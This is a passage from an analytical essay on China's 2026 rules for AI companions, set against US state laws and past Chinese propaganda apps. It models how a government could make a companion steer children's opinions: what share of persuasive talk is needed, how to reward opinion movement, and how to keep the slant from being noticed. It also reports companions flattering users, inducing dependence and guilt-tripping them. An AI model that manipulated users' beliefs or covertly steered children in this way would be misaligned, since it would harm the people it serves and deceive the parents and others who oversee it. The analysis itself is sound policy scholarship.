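Talking Tom and Miiloo probably give official answers because of rules that apply to every public chatbot in China. China also has special rules for companions, the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic AI interaction services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued them on 10 April with the Ministry of Public Security and three other government bodies. They forbid companions to produce content that conflicts with official values or to flatter users in certain ways. Both bans limit how much a companion can echo its user, but neither requires it to teach children anything.

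The law firm City-Yuwa has translated all 32 articles of the Measures into Japanese, in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The Measures are based on China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and on its regulations for protecting minors online. Article 1 gives their aims as the healthy development of companion services, national security, the public interest and the rights of citizens and organisations. The Measures cover services offered to the public in China. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they are unlikely to extend to providers based abroad.

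### Official values and flattery

Article 8's prohibitions for companions begin with content that endangers national security, promotes "historical nihilism" (the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own) or violates socialist core values. These are twelve official values, including patriotism and harmony.

The article restricts how far a companion can echo a user's opinions. Suppose a boy says his history textbook lies about a war. The companion can't agree if the regulator would regard its reply as historical nihilism. It may instead correct him, change the subject or say nothing, because the article covers only what the companion generates.

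The same article bans excessive catering to users, though translators disagree about how much this covers. The English summary in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists catering, inducing dependence and harming relationships as alternatives, so excessive catering alone would be an offence. City-Yuwa and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* describe a single offence, in which the catering leads to dependence or addiction and damages the user's real relationships.

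If the narrower reading is right, a companion that takes a girl's side in every quarrel breaks the rule only if she becomes dependent on it and her friendships suffer. That would be hard to prove, since even three weeks with an agreeable chatbot had only a small effect on people's social lives in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

Article 8 also bans psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions and harms their lawful rights and interests. The ban clearly applies to a companion that talks a child into buying virtual gifts. It fits the steering of a child's values much less well, since a child who changes her mind about a historical event may not have made any decision or lost anything the law protects.

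Article 10 is broader because it doesn't require harm. Providers may not make it a goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction. But a company that selects replies to increase thirty-day retention, as Chai did, could say that its goal is to satisfy customers. The article has no exception for officially approved aims, so on paper it would also forbid a companion designed to control children's minds for the state, though in practice the regulator would probably call such a product educational.

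Article 11 requires training data to come from lawful sources and conform to socialist core values. Providers must also clean and label the data, make it more diverse and use methods such as negative sampling, which shows a model examples of what to avoid. These requirements could affect a companion's default answers, but keeping unwanted material out of the data is very different from adding lessons on values.

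The final rules loosen a consent requirement that matters for echoing. The December 2025 draft required companies to get each user's separate consent before training models on their conversations. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) predicted that the CAC would soften or drop this requirement. Article 16 now requires separate consent only for interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information. A thumbs-up click probably doesn't count, so companies can apparently keep training companions on users' approval.

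### What minors may still use

Curl (2026), in *China Bans AI Companion Bots, Millions Bid Farewell to Virtual Partners*, has a headline that is simply wrong, since adults may still have companions, including romantic ones. The claim that China has banned all companions for minors is also wrong. Article 14 bans "virtual intimate relationships" for under-18s, such as virtual relatives and partners, and sets conditions for other companions:

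| Service | Under 14 | 14 to 17 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual partner or relative | Banned | Banned | Legal |
| Other companion | Legal with a parent's or guardian's consent, in minors' mode | Legal in minors' mode | Legal |
| Tutor without continuing emotional interaction | Outside the Measures | Outside the Measures | Outside the Measures |

The ban came late in the process. The draft would have let minors use emotional companions of any kind if a guardian agreed.

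It is unclear how the ban applies to AI friends. A talking rabbit can probably legally call itself a child's friend, but not the child's big sister. The wording is loose enough that the regulator could also treat a very close friendship as an intimate relationship.

In minors' mode, parents can receive safety alerts, see an overview of how the child uses the service, block particular characters and limit spending. Singer and Sheehan report that the draft would have given guardians summaries of the chats themselves. From an overview of use, a mother might learn that her son talks to a character for two hours a day, but not that the character has been explaining a border dispute to him.

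Article 2 excludes learning services that involve no continuing emotional interaction. This exclusion probably covers a program that marks fractions, but it may not cover an AI maths tutor that remembers a girl is afraid of exams and asks her about it every evening. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has written official commentary on China's AI rules, told Southern Metropolis Daily's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that the test is whether the emotional interaction continues over time.

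A more technical test comes from Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who helps draft Chinese standards. Singer and Sheehan describe his proposal, which has three criteria:

- The AI is actively recognising the user's emotions.
- What it recognises affects its replies.
- It has a structured empathetic style.

A dialogue that meets any two of these criteria would count as emotional interaction. An AI tutor that notices a pupil's frustration and explains more gently would meet two, so many good tutors might fall under the rules. Hong proposed this test for the draft rules, which did not yet require the interaction to be continuing.

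In September 2026 the CAC published another draft, on minors' internet use. It would ban "virtual relatives or companions", according to Digital Trends' *China aims a total ban on AI companions*, whose headline overstates the proposal. A lawyer cited in the article expects ordinary AI chats and functional role-play to stay outside the ban. Pplware's *China quer proibir "companheiros" de IA a menores de 18 anos* reports that the draft would also require a minors' mode for AI services that may affect the cognition of under-16s. This could include general assistants, which the Measures mostly don't regulate. The CAC set 17 October as the deadline for comments.

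### Assessment, filing and older rules

Providers must assess a companion's safety and report to the provincial internet regulator before launching it or adding companion features to another product. They must do so again when the companion reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, when new technology changes it substantially, or when it may endanger national security or the public interest.

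The assessment covers training data, responses to users in crisis, users' ages and hours of use, protection of minors, and complaints. It doesn't specifically cover whether users' opinions change. A company that edited a system prompt overnight, as xAI did with Grok, also might not have to report the change, because the edit might not add a feature or use new technology.

Companies must also file their algorithms with the regulator, which checks the filings every year. App stores have to verify a companion's assessment and filing before listing it. Companies that refuse to correct a violation can be fined up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 if users' lives or health have been harmed. Authorities can also suspend new registrations or order a service to stop. For a small seller, the app store check may matter more than the fines.

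The Measures build on China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, which require more generally that models uphold socialist core values. Singer and Sheehan explain that these rules gave companies no way to test for this. Some months later, TC260, a technical standards committee, issued a document on how to check both training data and a model's answers for illegal content. TC260 has also begun work on a standard to accompany the Measures.

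As published, China's generative AI rules (2023) don't cover organisations that offer no service to the public in China, so a toymaker that sells only abroad would not have to make its toys give official answers about Taiwan.

*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), by the law firm Han Kun, discusses ethics rules that took effect in April 2026 and turn general ethical principles into review procedures. Latham & Watkins note that certain high-risk projects affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health need an expert review. A companion designed to change children's values might well be such a project, whoever chose the values.

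### The July withdrawals

Several companies went further than the Measures required. Tencent removed companion characters from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. On 3 July ByteDance told users of Doubao, China's most popular chatbot, that it would remove their custom characters on 15 July, and Alibaba announced the same date for Qwen. NetEase Cloud Music announced that its companion app Miaoshi would close on 14 July, according to *Why AI 'girlfriends', virtual companions may no longer be accessible in China* in The Indian Express.

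Doubao's notice attributed the closure to product changes, but the date means it was almost certainly connected with the Measures. Zhang told Southern Metropolis Daily that the platforms were worried about characters that were built as tools but gradually became emotional companions. They had too many characters to check each one, so they closed the whole feature to be safe.

Doubao had more than eight million characters in May 2024, according to Soha's *Người dùng Trung Quốc đau buồn khi chia tay 'người tình AI'*. Checking each one for a minute would take one person about 67 years of full-time work. Doubao had 26 million monthly users at the time and 382 million by June 2026.

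*China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that users grieved for their companions, but nobody has published how many of the characters were boyfriends, and users had also made tutors and personal assistants. ByteDance kept a companion business. *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (The Straits Times) reports that ByteDance's notice sent users to a separate app, Maoxiang. Users had until 15 October to move their data there before Doubao deleted it.

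Moving to another service didn't work for some users. Soha describes a woman who had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a chatbot modelled on her former boyfriend. She joined a group defending users' rights, moved her data to Maoxiang and paid to build another copy elsewhere, but neither version felt the same.

Some companions may have changed before the rules took effect. In China News Weekly's *"擦边"，一夜终结* (2026), a user called Wu Han recalls that her "gentle older sister" companion became colder in April. When she asked for a hug, it told her she was too young for such things. She guessed from the character's tone alone that the platform had already begun adjusting its products.

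Doubao's ordinary chatbot still offers emotional support and company, according to *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions*, a report by the state media outlet Global Times. But a 16-year-old in Henan, who had used Doubao's companion characters when he didn't know whom else to talk to, stopped using the service after the characters disappeared.

Users who stayed with Doubao now talk to a personality that ByteDance wrote instead of one they had designed. This gives the company more control over tone and character. Political answers may have changed little, because the custom characters presumably ran on ByteDance's models too.

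### Enforcement up to December 2026

Chinese regulators acted against companion apps before the Measures existed. In June 2025, Shanghai's regulator summoned the makers of Zhumengdao over vulgar content that harmed minors. In spring 2026, Southern Metropolis Daily tested several apps and found that users could skip the youth mode with one tap and that many characters were sexually suggestive. The local regulator in Hangzhou then had one of them, EchoMe, taken down, and it was still missing from app stores in late July.

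A national campaign against misconduct by AI applications began in April and had removed more than 3,500 products by early July. Its first phase focused on AI agents that steal data or account details. An analyst quoted by Southern Metropolis Daily said the regulator had removed 14,000 agents in Shanghai. On 20 July the CAC announced that it was also targeting AI characters that produce suggestive or vulgar content.

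Compliance was uneven. One app that the newspaper tested again after 15 July had added identity checks but still offered sexualised characters. Global Times cites a Beijing News report that some minors had found ways around the age checks.

These reports mention no fine under the Measures and no company punished for a companion's political answers or excessive agreement. Filters may already stop most political violations before anyone sees them. Flattery is harder to police because no official threshold exists. Zhang said that regulators lack quantitative criteria for deciding when a companion is inducing addiction. In August, Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, told Legal Affairs Reference that someone still had to turn the principles into technical requirements that an auditor can check (*Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy*, 2026).

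Apple, not a Chinese regulator, carried out the best-known removal of late 2026. In November it took Talkie, a companion app from the Shanghai company MiniMax, off its App Store worldwide after journalists reported that the app's characters had sent sexual messages to children (Singh, 2026, *Apple removes Chinese AI chatbot from App Store over child safety concerns*). MiniMax's separate Chinese app, Xingye, was among those affected by the July rules, according to 聯合新聞網's *涉向未成年人傳性暗示訊息 蘋果下架AI聊天機器人Talkie*. Since the Measures protect only the public in China, a Chinese company may be able to offer foreign children a companion that it couldn't offer at home.

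### New York and California

Two American states have also regulated AI companions, but their laws don't prescribe values. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin compares these laws with the Chinese draft, describing the Chinese approach as "value embedding" and the American one as procedural defence.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. Providers must tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours after that, that the companion is not human. They must also refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $15,000 a day.

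California's law followed on 1 January 2026. It also requires referrals to crisis services, and it requires a notice that the companion is artificial wherever a reasonable person might be misled. Providers must remind minors every three hours to take a break, and must take reasonable steps to keep companions from showing them sexually explicit images or encouraging them to engage in sexual conduct. People who have suffered actual harm can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

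| | New York | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | No rule | No rule | Ban on excessive catering |
| Required values | None | None | Socialist core values |
| Rules on training data | None | None | Lawful sources, core values |
| Main enforcer | Attorney general | Users who sue | Government regulators |

California's original bill would have gone further on dependence by requiring companies to stop companions from rewarding minors unpredictably to keep them engaged. Legislators dropped this requirement after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that there was too little evidence of addiction to justify it. They also removed a requirement for independent audits after industry groups objected. Xin adds that American courts have treated computer code and platforms' editorial choices as protected speech, which makes it harder for legislators to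 regulate how a product works.

These laws also leave private owners free to steer users' values. A company could give a companion the slant of Gab's Arya and comply with both laws, as long as it provided the notices and crisis referrals and, in California, the protections for minors. In China, a private owner could not lawfully promote values that conflict with the official ones, but the Measures don't stop a companion from promoting the official values.

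Xin uses "value embedding" mostly to mean designing products that take account of users' weaknesses and their ties to other people, though the term could easily be misread as political indoctrination. A companion that tells a lonely boy to call his friend would be an example. She also admits that people's values differ and conflict, which makes it hard to align an AI system with them.

Her contrast is useful but slightly oversimplified. She examined only two US states, and her main analysis covers the Chinese draft, parts of which aren't in the final Measures. For example, the draft would have required a human to take over when a user announced a plan for suicide. The final Measures require providers to offer help and contact a guardian or emergency contact, but don't mention a human takeover.

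### Three readings of the Measures

Most of the new provisions fit the official explanation that they protect users from dependence. Companions must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They must also stop when a user asks to leave, which would outlaw the guilt-inducing replies that De Freitas and colleagues found in popular apps. Singer and Sheehan see the Measures as an extension of China's long campaign against young people's addiction to games and the internet. They also report that Chinese policy discussions often cite the death of a Florida teenager who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. New York and California require similar reminders, which suggests that legislators there had much the same worry, even though they were not trying to defend socialist core values.

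This explanation doesn't account for the values clauses, but they are weak evidence of another motive. The 2023 rules already required every public chatbot to uphold core values, and the drafters may have repeated the requirement out of habit.

Another interpretation is that the government wanted to remove an influence on young people that it could not supervise. The withdrawals had this effect because they removed millions of user-written characters that no official had reviewed. The September draft's concern with services that may affect children's "cognition" also supports this reading, although the word may refer to thinking skills rather than beliefs. Scientific American's *China's Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone* describes the December draft as emphasising "societal values" as well as users' safety.

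Officials' reported complaints were about sex, fake age checks and stolen data, which suggests that unsupervised political influence was not their main worry. The companies also chose to withdraw the characters, and ByteDance moved its users to another companion app.

According to Stanciuc, some users suspected that the government wanted them to find human partners and have children. Little in the rules supports this suspicion, because they ban virtual partners only for minors. A government trying to raise the birth rate would have more reason to ban them for adults.

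The remaining possibility is that the Measures are meant to make way for approved companions. Article 6 encourages providers to expand into cultural communication, child care, company for the elderly and support for people with special needs. Xin's account of the draft mentions cultural communication and the elderly but not children, so child care may have been added later. The government wanted more companions before it regulated them. Dong and Wang, in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), quote a 2025 State Council policy that calls for faster development of companion applications.

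Experts in the state press expect the rules to change the purpose of AI companions. In Science and Technology Daily's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), Huang Wenhong of a government-linked research institute predicts that the rules will drive out low-quality products built to attract traffic and favour products for education, culture and the elderly. The economist Zhu Keli makes a similar prediction in Beijing News' *告别"赛博恋人"？* (2026).

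One app, MoMood, already works a bit like this. When Southern Metropolis Daily tested it on 14 July, users under 18 had to enter a guardian's details and could no longer choose companions freely. They could choose only characters for two approved, non-political purposes, practising English and easing their moods.

Good evidence suggests that China wants useful companions for children, but very little suggests that it wants them to change children's opinions. Article 6 encourages "cultural communication", which could mean a talking museum guide or a character who teaches the Party's version of history. Ordinary industrial policy would explain this encouragement as well as a wish to change children's opinions would, especially since the same sentence also covers lonely pensioners.

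Protection from dependence is therefore the best-supported motive. The other two readings describe possible effects of the Measures better than known intentions, though a government can make use of an effect it didn't plan. The standard TC260 is preparing could help show whether that is happening. If it only tests whether companions avoid forbidden content and dependence, it will fit the official explanation. If it also gives children's companions higher marks for promoting particular values, the evidence for the approved-companions reading will be much stronger.

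## What a state would need to turn an echoing companion into a steering one

China's Measures mostly ban companions from saying certain things. A government that wanted companions to move children towards a position would also have to choose the position, control what the product says, find out whether children's views were changing, reward the product when they did, and keep children using it. Having few rival chatbots and little public attention would help.

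No known product meets all these conditions, but most of them exist somewhere:

| Requirement | Closest case | What the case lacks |
|---|---|---|
| A stated target position | Talking Tom and Miiloo, which gave China's official line on Xi or Taiwan | Positions on the everyday questions children ask |
| Power over training data, prompts or filters | Grok's overnight edits, and China's rules for public chatbots | Evidence that a government has used this power to persuade children |
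| A measure of users' views over time | The persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues | Children, and a product on sale |
| An objective that rewards movement towards the target | The reward model for persuasion in the same experiments | Children, and a product on sale |
| A reason for children to keep using the product | CHAI and Meta's characters (enjoyment), El Salvador's tutors (school) | Evidence that children keep listening when the product contradicts them |
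| Few rival chatbots | China, where all public chatbots have to follow the same content rules | A small number of sellers |
| Low visibility | The slanted writing assistant, which few users noticed | A slant that stays hidden for months among millions of users |

### Reciting a line and learning to persuade

The biggest gap is the lack of a way to measure children's opinions and reward the model for changing them. Nobody appears to have trained a children's product on how far its users' opinions moved. A government doesn't need such training to make a toy recite a sentence about Taiwan, since Talking Tom's makers apparently managed with an official position and a model that stuck to it. But a company that never measures children's views can't tell whether the sentence persuades them, bores them or makes them laugh, so it can't improve it.

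Measurement also requires a more precise target than a ban does. A child's agreement with "Taiwan is part of China" can be scored from 0 to 100, but "harmony", one of China's twelve core values, is too vague to score this way. If a boy asks whether he should report a friend who cheated, officials who all believe in harmony could disagree about the right answer. A regulator can tolerate this vagueness because it only has to recognise bad replies. A developer who wants to reward movement towards a position has to specify that position for each question.

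The power to change a companion's answers is the easiest condition for a government to meet. Officials could hardly write prompts for every companion app, but most small sellers probably build on a few large models and, like Miiloo's maker, may pass on those models' political answers.

Measuring what children really think may be the hardest requirement to meet. The adults in the persuasion experiments had nothing to lose by telling the truth, but a child who suspects that her companion reports to someone may give the approved answer whatever she thinks. The developer could then mistake converging answers for converging opinions, and training on those answers would reward the companion for teaching children what to say. The data would become less reliable the more the government punished opinions it considered wrong. A companion could instead infer views from ordinary chat, but children's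 chats probably reveal little about their politics.

Asking children about their politics also makes the product more conspicuous. A parent would probably notice a monthly questionnaire about a border even if they missed a slanted answer about it.

### How much pushing it takes

A companion doesn't have to choose between amplifying a user's views and arguing with them. The earlier example of two users at +2 and -2 can show how much of each it would take to bring them together. Let s be the share of what the companion says on some question that argues for a target, T. In the rest, it voices the user's own view, x, multiplied by k. On average, the user hears:

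companion's position = s × T + (1 − s) × k × x

The user again moves a tenth of the way towards it at every step:

new x = x + 0.1 × [s × T + (1 − s) × k × x − x]

Both users hear the same s × T, so it cancels when we subtract one user's view from the other's:

new distance = old distance × [1 + 0.1 × ((1 − s) × k − 1)]

The distance shrinks only if (1 − s) × k is less than 1. Rearranging gives the condition for convergence:

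s > 1 − 1/k

For k = 1.5, more than a third of what the companion says on the question has to argue for the target. The threshold rises with amplification, from a sixth for k = 1.2 to half for k = 2. The share counts only what the companion says on that question, so one that talks about football nearly all the time could still be above the threshold.

To find where the users meet, note that a user stops moving when the companion says exactly what she already thinks:

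x = s × T + (1 − s) × k × x, so x = s × T / [1 − (1 − s) × k]

If k is above 1, the denominator is smaller than s, so for a positive target the meeting point is higher than T. This happens because when a user reaches the target at +3, the companion still amplifies her view to +4.5 in the rest of what it says, which pulls her past it.

| Share arguing for +3 (k = 1.5) | User who began at +2, after ten steps | User who began at -2, after ten steps | Distance | Eventual meeting point |
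|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | +3.1 | -1.8 | 4.9 | None |
| One third | +3.0 | -1.0 | 4.0 | None |
| Half | +2.9 | -0.2 | 3.1 | +6.0 |
| Four fifths | +2.7 | +0.8 | 1.9 | +3.4 |

The scale ends at +5, so with a meeting point of +6, both users would end up as extreme as the scale allows. A government that wanted moderate supporters could get fanatics instead. To keep the meeting point on the scale, it would have to raise the share to at least five ninths.

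At exactly one third, the companion always voices the user's view plus one point, like the last companion in the earlier example.

A state can move users towards its target with a smaller share than it needs to make them converge. With a share of one fifth, the two users move apart, but both move towards the target's side. The user at -2 starts moving up once the share passes one sixth. With a share of one tenth, she moves down to about -2.5 after ten steps. A government that cared more about the average than about agreement might be content with a share much smaller than a third.

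### What the threshold assumes

The arithmetic depends on several doubtful assumptions: that people move the same fraction of the way towards any message, however far it is from their own view; that they never leave; that k and s are the same for everyone and don't change; and that nobody else talks to them about the question.

It is also uncertain whether k is above 1 in real products. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together even though it mostly raised points on the user's side. In this model, that would happen if the chatbot voiced a milder version of each user's view. Their chatbot's sycophancy was about average when they sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other AI models from eight companies. They also found no clear trend towards more sycophantic models over time. People who used AI at least weekly converged more than others.

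If k is below 1, the threshold disappears. The users converge without any pushing, and any push moves the meeting point towards the target but not past it. With k = 0.8 and half the companion's talk arguing for +3, they meet at +2.5. A government might find it easier to steer people with a balanced general assistant than with a companion that amplifies whatever they say. But that experiment mostly covered topics on which people had no long-standing opinions, so k could well be higher for a companion and a teenager with strong views about immigration.

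The value of k might also change over time. *Teacher Knows It Best*, a 2026 paper on the mathematics of sycophancy, describes a model by Gallacher in which the chatbot's sycophancy changes in response to the user's satisfaction, and this feedback moves the user toward false belief faster. If a seller kept training its companion on approval and k rose from 1.5 to 2, a share of 40% that previously brought users together would let them drift apart.

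*Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) also drops the assumption that nobody else influences the user, by adding "teachers" who can shift a society's average opinion. When the teachers start with the same false belief as everyone else, a few who quickly realise their mistake work better than many who realise it slowly. This result comes from equations rather than observations of people, but it suggests that a few well-informed adults around a child could matter more than many who are slow to notice a problem.

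### The user who leaves

Users tend to enjoy open disagreement less than agreement, so a companion that pushes harder may lose the people it is pushing. In the model, these would be users who start on the opposite side from the target. The user at +2 at first hears +3 whatever the share s, because his amplified view coincides with the target, so he has no reason to notice the push. The user at -2 hears 6s − 3, which is 6s − 1 points from her own view.

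Suppose she deletes the app if it strays more than three points from what she thinks. She then stays as long as the share is no higher than two thirds, so between one third and two thirds the users converge without her leaving. If she tolerates only one point of disagreement, that range disappears, because she leaves as soon as the share passes one third. These limits are invented, but pushing would mainly drive away the users whom a government most wanted to change.

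A company paid by subscription would lose revenue if steering annoyed users enough that they cancelled. It might quietly steer users less when they seemed annoyed, and a regulator who tested the product while posing as a polite, agreeable user would not find out. A government could offer the company compensation, but neither of them could easily measure what the government was paying for.

Governments have other ways to keep people from leaving. They can make the companion compulsory, ensure that every rival gives the same answers, or surround the political content with things people like. China has tried the first and last in an app for adults.

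### An app people had to open

In January 2019, the Chinese Communist Party's propaganda department launched Xuexi Qiangguo, an app for studying politics and much else. The name means roughly "study to make the nation strong", and the word for "study" is also a pun on Xi Jinping's surname, according to China Media Project. The app had more than 180 million users by June 2020, according to *The Platformization of Propaganda* (Liang, Chen and Zhao, 2021). *The Iron Fist in a Digital Glove* (Zhu, 2025) places it among many platforms the Party uses to manage its 95 million members, and describes some with digital personal files and penalties for members who take part too little.

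The app Xuexi Qiangguo is nearly the opposite of a companion because, in terms of the model, it always argued for the target and never echoed the user. Liang and colleagues used it for about three months in 2019 and found that everybody got the same home page, with news about Xi at the top. Users couldn't rearrange the page, and the app didn't recommend articles based on their tastes.

The Party relied on points and employers to get people to use the app. Users could earn up to 59 points a day: one for logging in, 25 for reading, watching and similar activities, 27 for quizzes, and six for things like comments and subscriptions. They could exchange points for books or phone data and see how they ranked in their study group. Local authorities then set quotas. Chinascope, citing Radio Free Asia, describes a notice from a development zone in Jiangxi province that required all staff to earn at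 least 30 points a day.

A quota of 30 points doesn't require much political study. On a day when all four kinds of quiz were available, a user could earn 27 points from them, one for logging in and two for subscribing to accounts, without opening an article. Three of the four kinds of quiz came with hints, so users could always find the answers.

Many people treated it as a chore. In late 2019, Liang and colleagues collected 5,574 posts by individuals on Weibo, a Chinese social network, and read a sample closely. Some users said that their employers criticised or fined them if they scored too low. Others avoided the politics by watching television series or learning Spanish on the app. Some paid for services that faked study for them and earned them 40 to 50 points a day. A press report republished by the Central Tibetan Administration describes at least a dozen cheating products, one of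 which had more than 1,000 customers. According to Chinascope, an employee of a safety office in the same Jiangxi zone wrote software to collect points automatically.

Interviews give a more mixed picture. For *Learning for the Rise of China*, Lu and Xu (2020) interviewed 28 active users in the summer of 2019. All had started using the app because their workplace or Party unit required or recommended it. A sales associate said part of her monthly pay depended on her score. But 12 also used the app for entertainment, 10 said it gave them patriotic feelings, and nine used it to learn. A police officer said it had made him realise he should contribute something to his country.

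Interviewees said that most organisations stopped enforcing use of the app in May 2019. Some people then explored the parts they liked, such as free university courses, while others used the app less. One civil servant said it was a pity that he no longer wanted to open it, even though he had found interesting things there. He had apparently learned to open it for the assessment, and he stopped when the assessment ended.

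The 28 interviewees were all adults who had used the app for at least three months, and 23 were Party members, so the sample probably makes the app look more popular than it was. They were speaking to strangers about a Party product, and six declined to be recorded, so some may have exaggerated their patriotism.

Neither group of researchers could tell whether the app changed anyone's politics. Liang and colleagues point out that a high score does not imply more knowledge or loyalty, and that the app may backfire by annoying people. The Party thus had detailed daily records of what millions of people did but no obvious measure of their beliefs. It may not have minded, because if it partly wanted officials to show obedience, points measured that well even if the app persuaded no one.

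### Limits on compulsion

The government later turned against this kind of compulsion, at least in its own apps. China Daily reports that by 2023 some officials had to sign in to more than ten apps every day and had less time for people's problems. In December 2023, the internet regulator published a policy against "fingertip formalism", its name for digital busywork. The policy barred the forced use of government apps and the use of ranking functions, according to China Media Project's *Fingertip Formalism* (2024).

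The policy seems to have had some effect. An official in a southern city told 中国新闻周刊 (2025), a Chinese news magazine, that he now had to study or check in on one or two government apps instead of five or six, and that his workplace no longer ranked people by their points. In a city in Zhejiang, teachers could download only apps on an approved list, which blocked many tasks unrelated to teaching.

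In early 2026, the State Council banned daily sign-ins, points-based rankings and compulsory downloads in government apps, with exceptions for cases such as emergencies. *Government Mobile Apps Get Standardized* (Lin, 2026) reports that the rules cover apps from government agencies, mass organisations and public institutions. Xuexi Qiangguo belongs to a Party department, so it is unclear whether the rules apply to it.

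Compulsion can replace enjoyment as a reason for children to open an AI companion, but not as a reason to pay attention to it. A school can make a pupil spend twenty minutes a day with an AI tutor, but it will find it harder to stop him from typing nonsense until the time is up or letting a classmate's chatbot answer for him. If the school also graded pupils on their opinions, they would soon learn which opinions earned good marks and could give those without believing them.

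A school tutor would still have one advantage over Xuexi Qiangguo, because pupils need help with fractions whether or not they like the tutor's politics, while few of the app's users needed its quizzes. The closest equivalent to these pupils was the half of interviewees who found the app useful for their jobs, and those in the private sector were less inclined to keep using it once it became voluntary.

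### Newspapers people chose to buy

China has also long had political media that people choose for themselves. Since 1978, it has allowed commercial newspapers, magazines and television channels, which need audiences to survive. These outlets might loosen the state's hold on opinion, since readers presumably want something livelier than official news.

In *Media Commercialization and Authoritarian Rule in China* (2012), the political scientist Daniela Stockmann argues that the effect of commercial media depends on the state's institutions, and that in one-party systems such as China's, such media promote the regime's stability. This somewhat surprised her. Leiden University's *How China is muzzling the commercial media* (2013) quotes her as saying that she had not expected sharp criticism from these media, but had expected them to cover politics somewhat differently from the official press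 and so encourage more debate. Part of her explanation is that many journalists don't want to disrupt society.

Stockmann's finding suggests that a product can depend on pleasing people and still serve a government. A newspaper can attract readers with crime, sport and celebrity news, follow their tastes on most subjects, and keep to the official line on a few. Readers may trust it more than a Party paper because they chose it and most of it has nothing to do with the Party. A companion could similarly take a girl's side about her homework and her friends, and give the official answer on the rare occasions when she asks about Taiwan.

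In the model, such a companion pushes hard on a few questions and echoes the user on the rest. It loses few users because hardly anyone leaves over a subject that comes up twice a year. The state also gains little from such rare conversations, unless the child has no other source on the subject or believes whatever her companion tells her.

A companion would be more useful to a government than a newspaper in two ways. It can give each child a different answer in private, while a newspaper prints the same article for everybody. It also hears back from the child at once, while an editor learns about readers slowly from sales and letters. But a newspaper has human editors who understand what officials want without being told, while a chatbot can embarrass everyone involved by repeating the official line in unrelated conversations, such as one about baseball.

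Commercial media can also follow their audience only as far as the state allows. If readers want news of a scandal that officials have declared off limits, a newspaper has to disappoint them, and if it does so often, they may stop believing it on other subjects. A companion that is warm about everything except one war could have the same problem. Stockmann's work shows that media can be both popular and loyal to the state, but she studied media from before companions and largely from before smartphones, so it doesn't show that this combination would survive in an app children use every night.

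### When echoing is enough

In many places, a government may not need companions to steer. If a child's parents, teachers and television already give the official view, she will bring that view to her companion, and a companion that merely agrees will strengthen it. The government can benefit just by letting companies sell agreeable companions, without setting a target, taking measurements or rewarding persuasion.

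Suppose 90 of 100 children start at +2 on some official position and the other 10 start at -2. After ten steps with a companion that amplifies by 1.5, the first group reaches about +3.3 and the second about -3.3. The average rises from 1.6 to 2.6, although the companion has no position of its own. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that someone had steered the children. Examining the two groups separately would show that they had moved in opposite directions.

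This objection is serious, and for much of China it is probably right about the subjects that schools cover thoroughly. It also fits commercial incentives better than any plan to steer does, since steering can annoy customers. A government that reasons this way would mostly care about keeping companions from contradicting what children learn elsewhere, and Article 8 of the Measures reads much like a rule with that aim.

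But pure echoing also strengthens dissenters' views and may even create new dissenters, which is awkward for a government. In Batista and Griffiths's model, an agreeing chatbot makes people more certain without changing how likely they are to settle on one belief or another. Suppose 100 pupils are each 90% sure of the official account of a war. If an agreeing chatbot kept talking to them until they were all certain, about 90 would be certain that the account was true and about ten that it was false, even though all of them had started out believing it with some doubt.

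That outcome depends on pupils sometimes voicing their doubts to the chatbot and on the chatbot backing them. Many pupils would never voice them, and teachers would correct some of those who did. A filter that stops the companion from agreeing with dissent would also prevent that outcome. In the example with 100 children, a perfect filter would leave the ten at -2 while the other ninety moved to +3.3. A cautious government could therefore get most of what it could want from an echoing companion with a filter, without having it try to persuade anyone.

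### Children for whom it fails

A filter can stop a companion from encouraging dissent, but it can't change a dissenter's mind. A child from a Tibetan, Uyghur or Christian family, or one whose parent the government has imprisoned, may hear one history at home and another at school. If she talks openly to a companion that only echoes her views, it will agree with her, or won't respond if a filter blocks the subject. To bring her closer to the official view, the companion would have to argue for it.

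It would also have to compete with her family. Take the girl at -2 and a companion that spends half its talk on the question arguing for +3. Left alone with it, she would eventually drift to the far end of the scale. Now add a father who argues for -2 and whom she heeds exactly as much as the companion. Her view then settles where the two pulls cancel out:

(1.5 + 0.75 × x − x) + (−2 − x) = 0, so x = −0.4

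She ends up close to neutral. A government might still see that as a success, because a child who no longer feels strongly is less likely to cause trouble, but the father would see it as a loss. Neither number shows what would happen in real families, where a child is likely to trust her father more than an app, at least until she is about fourteen.

Such a child may also have learned at home what not to say to strangers or machines. If she never reveals her view, the companion will give her its default answer, which in China would be the official line, even if the product was designed only to agree with her. No published study seems to have examined how companions respond to children from minority or dissenting families, and doing so in China could put the families at risk.

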